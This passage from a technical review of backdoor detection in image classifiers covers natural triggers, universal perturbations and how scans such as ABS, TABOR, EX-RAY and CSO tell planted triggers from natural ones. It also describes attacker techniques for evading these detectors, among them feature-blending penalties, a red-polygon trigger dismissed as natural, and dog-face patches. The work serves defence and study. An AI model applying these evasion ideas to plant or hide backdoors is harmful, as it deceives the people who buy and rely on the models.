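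*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single faint pattern can change the labels that a clean network gives to most photographs. The search for such a pattern goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the search finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to the pattern, and then shrinks the pattern back to a fixed maximum size. When each colour value could change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images in six networks trained on ImageNet.

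The search accepts any wrong label, but the network assigns most of the perturbed images to a few labels. For the GoogLeNet network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label given to most of that class's perturbed images. The arrows formed separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in a group pointed to the same label. The researchers call these labels dominant and suggest that they take up large regions of the space of possible images.

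They also explain why one pattern can work on so many images. They computed the shortest step that changes each image's label and found that these steps point in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, a universal pattern would have to be at least ten times larger than the ones they found. A random combination of the 100 directions that best summarise the steps changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random pattern of the same size. One step can therefore take images of many classes across their boundaries at once, as a trigger does.

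In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) measured how dominant the labels are. They looked for a pattern that changes the network's last layer of features as much as possible, again without aiming at any class. The table shows how nine clean ImageNet networks classified the perturbed images. The last three networks are vision transformers.

| Network | Share in the most common class | Share in the five most common |
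|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35% | 61% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% | 84% |
| VGG16 | 93% | 96% |
| VGG19 | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 92% |
| ResNet152 | 86% | 93% |
| DeiT-Ti | 78% | 83% |
| DeiT-S | 64% | 74% |
| DeiT-B | 79% | 81% |

With 1,000 classes, an even spread would put 0.1% of the images in each. In GoogLeNet and both VGG networks, the most common class was brain coral.

This is a problem for methods that identify the target as the class whose share of predictions rises most under a universal perturbation. InverTune found its "mushroom" target from a rise of 97 percentage points, but brain coral's share rises by about 93 points in the clean VGG16 network. The two experiments used different models and kinds of perturbation, but evidently a network can assign nearly all perturbed images to one class without having a backdoor.

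In all nine networks, the most common class was also the label that the network gave to the pattern without a photograph. The pattern seems to affect the label more than the photograph does. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, using the activations of seven networks. In the deeper layers, a perturbed photograph produced activity concentrated in fewer neurons than usual, much as the pattern alone did. They infer that a few strong features decide the label. Their patterns were designed to produce a chosen class and succeeded on 58% to 99.7% of images, depending on the network.

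Most scans aim at one class at a time, so it matters whether a dominant label still stands out when the search aims at each class in turn. Ye and colleagues tested this on VGG16 with brain coral and ten randomly chosen classes. Their patterns worked on 94% of images for brain coral and 73% to 84% for the others. An older search method reached 91% for brain coral and 24% to 82% for the others. With either method, a scan that compares success rates at a fixed perturbation size, as SmoothInv and CLIP-Inspector do, would have ranked brain coral first. Brain coral's lead over the weakest class was much larger with the older method, so a clean class may stand out partly because the search did badly on other classes.

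### Similar classes and strong features

Some classes are easy to reach because they hardly differ from another class. Liu and colleagues give an example from the second round of the TrojAI competition, whose models classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. In clean model #123, two classes are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS searched for a patch that would make the model classify the first sign as the second, and found one that resembles the second sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

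A better search would not have prevented this mistake, because the patch is small and does redirect the images. A person asked to repaint one sign as the other would change the same few pixels.

Look-alike classes are mainly a problem for scans that search pairs of classes. A patch that turns one octagonal sign into another may have no effect on a triangular sign, so it is unlikely to mislead a scan that looks for one patch that changes every class to the target. The models in that round had up to 25 classes, or up to 600 ordered pairs, and one pair of similar signs is enough to produce a natural trigger.

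A class can also be easy to reach because it has a strong feature that fits into a small patch. Liu and colleagues found such a feature in a clean ImageNet model they downloaded. The patch measures 25 by 25 pixels and shows something like the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. The model classified 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos when the patch was pasted into the top left corner, even though the hummingbirds were still visible.

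Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that searches for these perturbations tend to produce recognisable pieces of the target class. They grouped ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as birds and cats, and made a universal perturbation for each. They then cut 64 random squares out of a perturbation and tested each separately. The squares that worked best were those a person could recognise as part of the target class, such as a bird's head.

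The perturbations also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them across the image. Perturbations made for a single image fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. The two kinds came from the same search and differed only in whether the pattern had to work on one image or all of them. Trigger inversion also requires one pattern to work on many images, so for a clean class it will often produce features of that class. Classes with a compact, distinctive part, such as a face or a symbol, probably need fewer pixels than classes that a model recognises by their overall layout.

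The strong feature can lie outside the object. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. The classifier may then mistake a military base that has a pitch for a school, so an army could build a pitch to hide its base.

They looked for such habits in a real network that sorts satellite images into about 60 kinds of place. For each kind, they compared the network's error rate across conditions such as cloud cover, month and time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by more than 14 standard errors.

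The figure is somewhat inflated, because Reese and colleagues tried many time windows and reported the most extreme one. It also counts errors of every kind, so a condition that makes military bases look like many different places would score as highly as one that makes them all look like schools. Only the second would make a class resemble a target. Reese and colleagues suggest checking whether the models with high scores are also the ones that scans wrongly flag as backdoored, but they have not done so.

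### How common natural triggers are

According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second TrojAI round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The number depends on how large a trigger can be. Covering 80% of a photograph with a picture of another class will almost certainly change the predicted label, but nobody would call that a backdoor. ABS flagged more than 400 of these clean models as backdoored only when it was allowed patches of 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted triggers.

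Natural triggers can take forms other than patches. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for natural counterparts to 20 published kinds of backdoor attack. Forty of the models were image classifiers, and the rest dealt with text or program code. To count as a counterpart, a natural trigger had to change the input in the same way as the planted trigger and be no larger.

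One study found 315 natural triggers in clean models, with at least one in every model. In the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and the best existing scan tested found 65, all of them patches. In one clean ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the network assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch used for comparison had five times the area.

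The table shows how well the natural triggers worked on average in 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

| Kind of trigger | Average success |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture (composite) | 99.95% |
| Hidden pattern over the whole image | 95.5% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise colours | 89.8% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blend | 86.4% |
| Patch that moves and changes with the image | 83.6% |
| Reflection, as if through glass | 79.7% |
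| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| A few altered pixels that depend on the image | 57.7% |
| Warp | 31.5% |

Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per model and list the best result, so the averages overstate how easy a typical class is to reach. But the best result is the right one for judging false positives, because a scan also picks the most extreme class. The composite figure is unsurprising, since half of the picture shows something else.

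Warps are the exception. According to Tao and colleagues, a warp twists lines in a very specific way that doesn't occur in ordinary photographs, so nothing in a clean network's training would lead it to associate a warp with any class. If that is right, a reliable warp recovered by a scan is much better evidence of a backdoor than a reliable patch.

They also tested a kind of trigger that alters a picture's frequencies instead of its pixels. None of the 20 attacks uses this kind of trigger, which worked on 89% of images on average.

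Outlier tests can wrongly flag a clean model because natural triggers are much smaller for some classes than for others. If every class in the model had a natural trigger of about the same size, an outlier test would find nothing unusual. A scan with a fixed limit, such as ABS or K-Arm, would still flag the model if the triggers were smaller than the limit.

### The clean models that fooled most teams

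Reese and colleagues looked for natural triggers by starting with the clean models that detectors misclassified. For each TrojAI round, they took every team's best entry and picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams had judged to be backdoored. These are the counts for the image classification rounds.

| Round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|---|
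| 1 | 50 | 7 |
| 2 | 72 | 2 |
| 3 | 144 | 11 |
| 4 | 144 | 6 |
| 11 | 108 | 1 |

Altogether that is 27 of 518 models, or about 5%. In the second round it is only 3%, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 40%. Both figures can be right, because a model can contain a natural trigger without fooling most of the detectors. The teams had tuned their entries on labelled models from the same round, and Liu and colleagues had developed a filter for discarding natural triggers, so such triggers may be common even if a well-tuned detector usually handles them.

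Reese and colleagues looked for what the misjudged models had in common by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 same-sized random groups of clean models. Over all the rounds, including those with text models, the misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to make it misclassify them. In some rounds, many of the misjudged models came from the same dataset. In round 4, the strength of the adversarial training was the only setting that stood out.

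This is weak evidence about causes. Round 4 had only six misjudged models, and testing many settings one at a time with a 95% threshold will produce some differences by chance. Many clean models with the same settings were judged correctly. Reese and colleagues conclude only that certain settings raise the chance of a misjudgement, and they didn't establish that the misjudged models contained natural triggers.

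In Tao and colleagues' tests on ImageNet models, mild adversarial training did not remove natural triggers. Patches no larger than planted ones still worked more than 70% of the time. Only the strongest training made the natural patches larger than planted ones, and it also lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to 56%.

Reese and colleagues then searched for natural triggers directly, in the traffic-sign models of round 11. They optimised a patch for each model, first to make the model misclassify the signs and then to make it assign them all to the same wrong class. They placed some patches in the corner of the picture and others on the sign, in three sizes each. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the planted polygons. They also reproduced the fog, rain and other effects found in the training images, so that a patch had to work under realistic conditions.

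Large patches worked well in both clean and backdoored models. A 48-pixel patch in the corner of a 256-pixel image is practically a second sign, and the model classifies that one instead. A 16-pixel patch in the corner usually worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign did somewhat better, but they worked more than 80% of the time only in backdoored models.

In many of those cases the search had found the planted backdoor. When the signs belonged to a source class, 73% of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time led to the attacker's target class, and most of them resembled the real trigger. When the signs belonged to another class, 18% led to the target class of some planted trigger. After Reese and colleagues removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the success rates in clean and backdoored models looked much the same. No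 small patch on a sign then worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

The researchers tested whether the patches' content mattered by replacing it with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign. Black and noise had no effect in the corner. Black patches sometimes worked on the sign itself, probably by covering something important, but the optimised patches always did best.

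Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, and that they did not seem to distort the programme's scores. The first conclusion is well supported for these models, but the second is less so. The patch tests used the round with the fewest misjudged clean models, one out of 108, so they can't show whether natural triggers caused the errors in round 1, where most teams misjudged 14% of the clean models.

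The results also differ from those of Tao and colleagues, who found natural patches that worked at least 75% of the time in every CIFAR-10 model. Their patches didn't have to work in fog and rain, and the round 11 models had received varying amounts of adversarial training. The strength of natural triggers evidently depends on the task and the training.

### Comparing each class with its own history

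If a class is easy to reach because of what its pictures look like, it should be easy to reach in any clean model trained on those pictures. Tao and colleagues tested something close to this on CIFAR-10. They built natural triggers that worked on three networks with different architectures, then tried them on five other networks trained on the same images. Most triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. They conclude that natural triggers come mainly from the dataset. Changing the training settings had less effect. A smaller batch size, for example, lowered the success rates by about 20%, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images.

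This suggests a different way to judge a scan's scores. Instead of comparing the classes of the suspect model with one another, the defender can scan several clean models for the same task and record the scores of each class. If class $i$ has an average score of $\mu_i$ in the clean models, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and a score of $s_i$ in the suspect model, its distance from its own history is

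$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

A strongly negative value means that the class has become much easier to reach than it normally is.

In an invented example with ten classes, each class's score is the size of its smallest trigger. In clean models, class 3 averages 35 with a standard deviation of 5, perhaps because it has a strong feature that fits in a small patch. Every other class averages 80 with a standard deviation of 8. In the suspect model, class 3 scores 33 and class 7 scores 45, while the other eight classes score 68, 72, 75, 79, 81, 84, 88 and 92.

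Within the suspect model, the median is 77 and the median absolute deviation is 8, which becomes 11.86 after multiplying by 1.4826. The two comparisons then give these results:

| Class | Score | Average in clean models | Anomaly index | Distance from own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 35 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 45 | 80 | 2.7 | −4.4 |

Comparing classes within the model flags both class 3 and class 7 but ranks class 3 first, so a defender who picks only the top class picks class 3. A defender who compares the scores with the baseline picks class 7, because a score of 33 is normal for class 3, while class 7 was never nearly this easy to reach in the baseline.

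The comparison within the model would also flag class 3 in nearly every clean model for this task, since its usual score of 35 is far below the other classes' 80. Repeating the scan or running it on more images would give the same wrong answer. Recognizing the error requires class 3's scores from other clean models.

The baseline can miss the backdoor if the attacker chooses class 3 as the target. Suppose the planted trigger has a size of 40. The natural trigger is already smaller, so the class may still score about 35, which looks normal against the baseline. Comparing classes within the model does pick out class 3, but it would have done so without the backdoor.

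The defender also needs enough clean reference models to estimate each class's average and spread. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the defender wants to flag at most 5% of clean ten-class models, which allows a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each class. With five reference models, the defender can flag a class only if it scores at least 5.0 standard deviations below its average. With ten the threshold is 3.4, and with twenty it is 2.9. In the example, class 7 is well past the threshold for ten reference models but doesn't reach the one for five.

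### Where the reference models would come from

Training ten clean models takes trustworthy training data, which a defender with only the finished model doesn't have. The reference models also have to resemble the suspect model closely. Ye and colleagues tested nine networks that classify the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. GoogLeNet and the two VGG networks had the same dominant label, but the other six each had a different one. Even ResNet50 and ResNet152, which differ mainly in their number of layers, had different dominant labels. Tao and colleagues found that many natural triggers work better on networks of the same family than on others. A defender who builds the baseline from the wrong architecture could therefore overlook a suspicious class, or flag one that is merely typical of the suspect model's design.

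An unusual learning rate or an unbalanced training set can also make an honest supplier's model differ from the reference models, and the defender often can't tell from the finished model which settings the supplier used.

Defenders can sometimes use public models as references. Many organisations have trained standard architectures on ImageNet and published the models, so a defender with a suspect ImageNet classifier could download several of the same design. Some of those might also have backdoors, but a single backdoored reference would have limited effect if the defender used medians. If the suspect classifier was trained on a company's own photographs, the defender may not find any comparable public models.

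A certification body or large buyer that tests many models for one task is in a better position because it can train the reference models once and reuse them. The TrojAI teams had a similar advantage because each round came with labelled models from the same source as the test models. Reese and colleagues report that methods that examine only a model's weights worked best on small models that had such reference sets.

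Liu and colleagues suggest that anyone who publishes a model should also publish how similar its classes are, so that users know which natural triggers to expect. This would be easy for suppliers because they have the training data, but a dishonest one could list the target class among those that are naturally easy to reach.

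## Can a planted trigger be told from a natural one?

A defender without clean reference models has to judge a suspicious trigger from the suspect model alone. One early method used only the trigger itself, on the assumption that attackers plant small, neat stickers and that natural triggers are messier.

### Penalising patterns that don't look like stickers

*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) searched one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier for triggers, using a mask and a pattern as Neural Cleanse does. Some of the false triggers were specks scattered over the picture, some covered most of it, and others were compact but sat on top of the sign. Even when the search found the planted trigger, the result sometimes included many extra pixels around it.

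They responded by adding four penalties to the loss. Here $M$ is the mask, $\Delta$ the pattern, $x$ a clean image with true label $y$, and $t$ the candidate class.

- A size penalty adds the L1 and L2 norms of the mask, and does the same for any colour left in the pattern outside the mask.
- A scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries. Sixteen separate opaque pixels score 64, a solid 4 by 4 square scores 16, and the same square in a corner of the image scores only 8.
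- A covering penalty, $\ell(y, f(x \odot (1-M)))$, blanks out the masked area and is large if the model then fails to recognise the image.
- The last penalty, $\ell(t, f(M \odot \Delta))$, is large unless the model assigns the trigger to the candidate class when it appears alone on an empty background. This is meant to strip away pixels that don't contribute to the misclassification.

Every class still ends up with some trigger, so TABOR also replaces mask size as the detection statistic. For an image of $d$ by $d$ pixels, the new score is

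$$\log\frac{\text{size}}{d^2} + \log\frac{\text{scatter}}{d(d-1)} - \log a_{\text{att}} - \log a_{\text{crop}} - \log a_{\text{exp}},$$

where $a_{\text{att}}$ is the share of stamped images that the model assigns to the candidate class, $a_{\text{crop}}$ is its accuracy once the trigger is cut out again, and $a_{\text{exp}}$ measures how well the trigger works without the rest of the picture. A low score means a small, compact and effective trigger. Halving the size improves the score as much as doubling the success rate. The scores then go through the same median-based outlier test as in Neural Cleanse.

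The main test used 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, 20 backdoored models trained on 50 ImageNet classes, and one clean model for each dataset. The triggers were squares and Firefox logos in the corners of the image. Guo and colleagues report that TABOR correctly judged whether a backdoor was present in every setting, while Neural Cleanse missed many backdoors and flagged a clean model. However, two clean models are far too few to measure how often either method flags clean models. TABOR also typically flagged other classes along with the target. Guo and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, consider these extra flags harmless if the defender patches every flagged class.

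The penalties did make the recovered triggers match the real ones more closely. The F1 score combines the share of the recovered trigger that lies inside the real one with the share of the real one that the search recovered. Its average over each set of 20 models rose from 0.45 with Neural Cleanse to 0.64 with the penalties on traffic signs, and from about 0.1 to about 0.4 on ImageNet.

All of this assumes that the attacker puts a geometric shape or a common symbol in a corner. Guo and colleagues reason that attackers would avoid the middle because a trigger there could hide something a person needs to see, such as the number on a speed-limit sign. But the polygons in the TrojAI competition sat on the signs themselves, and the jeans in the natural-object attacks aren't confined to a corner either. A blend or filter trigger changes the whole picture, so a mask that covers it gets a large size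 penalty, and blanking out the masked area leaves nothing to recognise.

A natural trigger can also pass, because TABOR in effect tests whether a trigger resembles a sticker, and some natural triggers do. The junco patch described earlier was small, sat in a corner and left the hummingbird visible. The model may well recognise the patch as a junco without the rest of the picture, which the last penalty favours.

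### Comparing the trigger with the difference between two classes

Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to check what a trigger changes inside the network. If the trigger makes the network classify one traffic sign as another by changing the same features that normally distinguish the two signs, it is probably natural. EX-RAY uses this check to filter out natural triggers from those that ABS or another scan has already found.

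Comparing the network's activations for stamped images with those for real images of the target class can give the wrong answer. A natural trigger should bring the two closer together than a planted one does, but when Liu and colleagues measured the distance on two models from the second TrojAI round, it was 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74 for a natural one. Most activations have nothing to do with the difference between the two classes, so they only add noise.

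EX-RAY therefore looks for the few features that do matter. As in FeatureRE, $h$ is the first part of the network, which computes features, and $g$ is the second part, which turns them into a label. Take an image $x_s$ from the source class and an image $x_t$ from the target class. EX-RAY searches for the smallest mask $m$ for which

$$g\big((1-m)\odot h(x_s) + m\odot h(x_t)\big) = t \quad\text{and}\quad g\big((1-m)\odot h(x_t) + m\odot h(x_s)\big) = s.$$

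The mask selects which features the two images swap. Each entry of the mask stands for a whole feature map, the output of one filter across the picture. After the swap, the model must classify the source image as the target class and the target image as the source class.

The search starts with every mask entry at 1, which swaps all the features and therefore the predictions. It then shrinks the mask, putting a large weight on either condition whenever the swap stops working. Ten images per class give 100 possible pairs, so EX-RAY pairs the images at random and uses only ten pairs.

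EX-RAY does this twice. The first mask, $m_1$, separates clean source images from clean target images. The second, $m_2$, separates source images from the same images with the trigger added. The trigger counts as natural if

$$\sum \min(m_1, m_2) > 0.8 \times \min\Big(\sum m_1, \sum m_2\Big).$$

If $m_1$ selects ten feature maps and $m_2$ selects six, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural if they have at least five in common. The search is partly random, so two masks can have the same effect without overlapping much. EX-RAY therefore also classifies a trigger as natural if the masks are interchangeable, meaning that each produces the other's swaps on more than 80% of images. If every trigger found in a model is natural, EX-RAY reports the model as clean.

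The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by hiding features of the source class as well as by adding features of the target. In one clean model, Liu and colleagues first required only that source images become target images. The two masks then shared only one entry, even though the trigger looked like the symbol on the target sign. When the swap had to work in both directions, the masks largely agreed.

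The table shows how many backdoored and clean models ABS flagged, before and after EX-RAY discarded the triggers it considered natural.

| Models | Backdoored models flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
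| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false positives. It also discarded between 0% and 30% of ABS's correct detections, which Liu and colleagues describe as an increase in false negatives.

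Whether that is a good trade depends on how common backdoors are. In the first row, the detection rate falls from 92% to 72%, while the false accusation rate falls from 39% to 3%. If 1 model in 100 had such a backdoor, the share of correct accusations would rise from about 2% to about 17%.

Liu and colleagues chose ABS's limit on trigger size after trying several limits on these same models, so the results in the table may look slightly better than they should. The competition's hidden test models provide a fairer check. On those, adding EX-RAY to ABS raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. EX-RAY also helped Neural Cleanse in round 2, cutting false positives from 332 to 73 of the 552 clean models, though correct detections fell from 180 to 127 of the 252 backdoored models.

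EX-RAY can also make it practical to search for large triggers. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an aeroplane. To find such triggers in CIFAR-10 models, ABS had to allow patches of up to 600 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and it then flagged all 20 clean models as well as the 5 backdoored ones. With EX-RAY added, ABS flagged only 4 clean models and still flagged all 5 backdoored ones. In one backdoored model, the target class was "bird" but the recovered trigger had wheels, so it shared few features with real birds.

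EX-RAY can mistake a natural trigger for a planted one, and vice versa. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance made the model mistake one for the other. The trigger that ABS found didn't resemble the real difference between the signs, so EX-RAY kept it and the model was still wrongly flagged as backdoored. In one backdoored model, the main difference between the two signs was that one had a red border and the other a white one. The attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY dismissed it as natural.

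An attacker can create this second situation deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model with an extra penalty that made stamped images produce nearly the same activations as real images of the target class. They could still detect the backdoored model at every penalty strength, but only by wrongly flagging more clean models as the penalty grew, from none of 20 with the weakest penalty to 65% with a strong one. The strong penalty also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

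### Searching away from a class's own features

EX-RAY examines a trigger after the search has finished. CSO, which made MM-BD more accurate in the earlier comparison, changes the search itself.

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a linear classifier, which gives an input $z$ the score $w_k \cdot z$ for class $k$. They assume that after training, the weights $w_k$ of a clean class are a sum of that class's own training images, some counted more heavily than others. For the target class, the sum also includes stamped images of other classes.

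A simple detector would look for the input of length 1 with the highest score for each class. That maximum is just the length of $w_k$, so a clean class with strong features can beat the target. CSO adds a condition:

$$\max_z\; w_k \cdot z \qquad \text{with } \|z\| = 1 \text{ and } z \cdot x_i = 0 \text{ for every training image } x_i \text{ of class } k.$$

For a clean class, $w_k$ is a sum of multiples of the $x_i$, and each $x_i$ gives zero when multiplied by $z$, so the best possible score is zero. For the target class, the part of $w_t$ built from its own images also gives zero. This leaves $b_\perp$, the part of the stamped images' contribution that can't be written as a combination of the target's own images. The best input points along $b_\perp$ and scores $\|b_\perp\|$, which is positive.

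For example, suppose ordinary images of both classes vary only in their first two coordinates, and the trigger uses the third. The target has weights $(3, 4, 2)$ and a clean class has weights $(6, 2, 0)$. Without the condition, the target's maximum is 5.4 and the clean class's is 6.3, so the detector picks the wrong class. With the condition, only the third coordinate is available, so the maximums are 2 and 0 and the detector picks the target.

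The argument assumes that a class's weights come only from its own images and that those images don't span every direction. Both assumptions often fail. Yang and colleagues give the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, as an example of the first. But the standard multi-class perceptron also subtracts images that it wrongly assigned to the class, so a clean class may keep a positive score. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, each with 3,072 colour values, so a class's images almost certainly span every direction and leave no $z$ that satisfies the condition.

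For real networks, CSO uses features from the last convolutional layer instead of pixels, needs only about ten clean images per class, and replaces the strict condition with a penalty. It first learns a mask $v_k$ that selects the features of class $k$, by applying BTI-DBF's objective to only the clean images of that class. With one mask for all classes, the detection rate fell from 96% to 88% on a patch backdoor and from 70% to 36% on its mixed-label version.

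The penalty then measures how closely the features of the input under search, $h(z)$, resemble those of $D_k$, the clean images of the class:

$$C_k(z) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x \in D_k} \max\Big(0,\; \cos\big(h(z),\, v_k \odot h(x)\big)\Big).$$

Setting negative values to zero prevents the search from lowering its loss by making $z$ as unlike the class as possible, when $z$ only needs to be unrelated to it. Without this step, the two detection rates fell to 70% and 32%.

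A defender can add this penalty to the loss of most scans. With MM-BD, the search for class $k$ minimises

$$-\,\text{margin}_k(z) + 400\, C_k(z),$$

and the class's statistic is still the margin it reaches. With this weight, making $z$ more similar to the class by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it increases the margin by more than 40.

CSO works best when the trigger's features differ from the target class's own, and Yang and colleagues measured the difference. In models with a patch backdoor, clean source images had an average similarity of 0.39 to images of the target class, and adding the patch lowered it to 0.32. The patch evidently worked without making the images look like the target inside the network. Reducing the number of colours raised the similarity from 0.26 to 0.63, compared with 0.73 between real images of the target. This may be why MM-BD with CSO found only 36% of the targets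 of colour-reduction backdoors.

### A trigger made from the target's own features

Yang and colleagues then challenged their own assumption. They chose "dog" as the target class and took a 16-by-16-pixel picture of a dog's face. They blended a random 8-by-8-pixel piece of the face into each poisoned image, so that the poisoned images together contained all of the face's features. The table shows the results for MM-BD with CSO. The similarity row compares stamped images with images of real dogs, which had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.68 among themselves.

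| Opacity of the patch | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Similarity to real dogs | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Targets found | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% |

CSO did surprisingly well, even when the stamped images were almost as dog-like to the network as real dogs. The penalty discourages dog features without forbidding them, so a backdoor that produces a large enough margin can still stand out. But the experiment used only one target class. It would also help to know how often the same patch makes a clean model classify an image as a dog. At an opacity of 0.8 a person can see the dog's face, so a clean model might respond to it too.

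The targets of other attacks are harder to find. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose learned perturbation steers the network's hidden activations towards a chosen pattern. DRUPE makes the features of triggered images blend in with those of clean ones. MM-BD with CSO found 56% of Narcissus targets and 60% of DRUPE targets, compared with 16% and 4% for MM-BD alone.

The dog's face would also be a problem for TABOR and EX-RAY. A small, solid patch of dog in a corner satisfies all four of TABOR's penalties, whether somebody planted it or the network learned it from ordinary photographs. TABOR might find the planted patch, but its penalties wouldn't distinguish it from the natural one. EX-RAY would probably dismiss both, because it defines a natural trigger as one that uses the features separating the two classes. The red polygon escaped detection for that reason, even though the attacker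 hadn't tried to avoid it.

An attacker can also strengthen a natural trigger that the model already has, which is how Guo and colleagues describe the Trojan Attack. A defender then sees an unusually strong version of a trigger that the model could have had without an attack.

In the extreme case, no test of the finished model can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one. Suppose one model's training set includes photographs of people wearing T-shirts with dogs' faces on them, which careless annotators have labeled "dog". A second model's training set includes the same photographs and labels, but a supplier put them there on purpose. If everything else about the training is identical, the two models are identical, even though only the second contains a planted backdoor.

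### Should a natural trigger count?

Tao and colleagues argue that the origin of a trigger shouldn't matter. Under their definition, an accurate model has a backdoor vulnerability if one fixed way of altering images sends most of them to a chosen class while people still recognize what the images originally showed. They deliberately leave out any requirement that someone planted the trigger. They compare this to software, where a security hole is dangerous whether a programmer created it deliberately or by mistake. An attacker who has a copy of the model and a few images can search for a natural trigger without touching the training data.

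Guo and colleagues had set natural triggers aside, arguing that defensive training removes most of them and that they work poorly in the real world. The first reason looks doubtful, since many of the natural patches that Tao and colleagues found in downloaded models survived mild adversarial training. The second has more support, because small natural patches were much less reliable than planted triggers in the TrojAI models that Reese and colleagues tested under simulated fog and rain.

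Liu and colleagues, by contrast, think it is wrong to blame the people who trained a model for its natural triggers, since any model that separates two similar kinds of bird may have one between them. They want backdoor scanners to meet the standard of virus scanners, which are of little use if they constantly flag harmless files. They advise users to stop using a model with a planted backdoor, but to keep using one with natural triggers carefully.

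*EX-RAY* and the later paper by Tao and colleagues answer different questions. They don't come from rival groups, since all six people who wrote *EX-RAY* also worked on the later paper. Someone running a face-recognition gate wants to know whether a stranger could get in by wearing a particular patch, regardless of who is responsible for the weakness. They should look for every small, reliable trigger. EX-RAY and CSO would be the wrong tools, because EX-RAY discards some of these triggers and CSO is designed to steer its search away from them.

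A buyer who intends to reject a model or accuse its supplier needs evidence of tampering. A small trigger alone is weak evidence, because many clean models have one. EX-RAY and CSO are better suited to this purpose, although they will miss some real backdoors. TABOR's penalties are useful mainly when the defender expects a sticker in a corner and wants a clear picture of it.

The distinction also affects repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on images that carried the recovered triggers but kept their correct labels. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy (2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the backdoored models). In one clean model, the trigger between cats and dogs was still among the smallest after the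 repair. Tao and colleagues, however, report that retraining against the natural triggers they found removed most of them and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

Replacing the model is more likely to remove a planted trigger than a natural one. If the weakness comes from the training images, a new supplier's model may share it.
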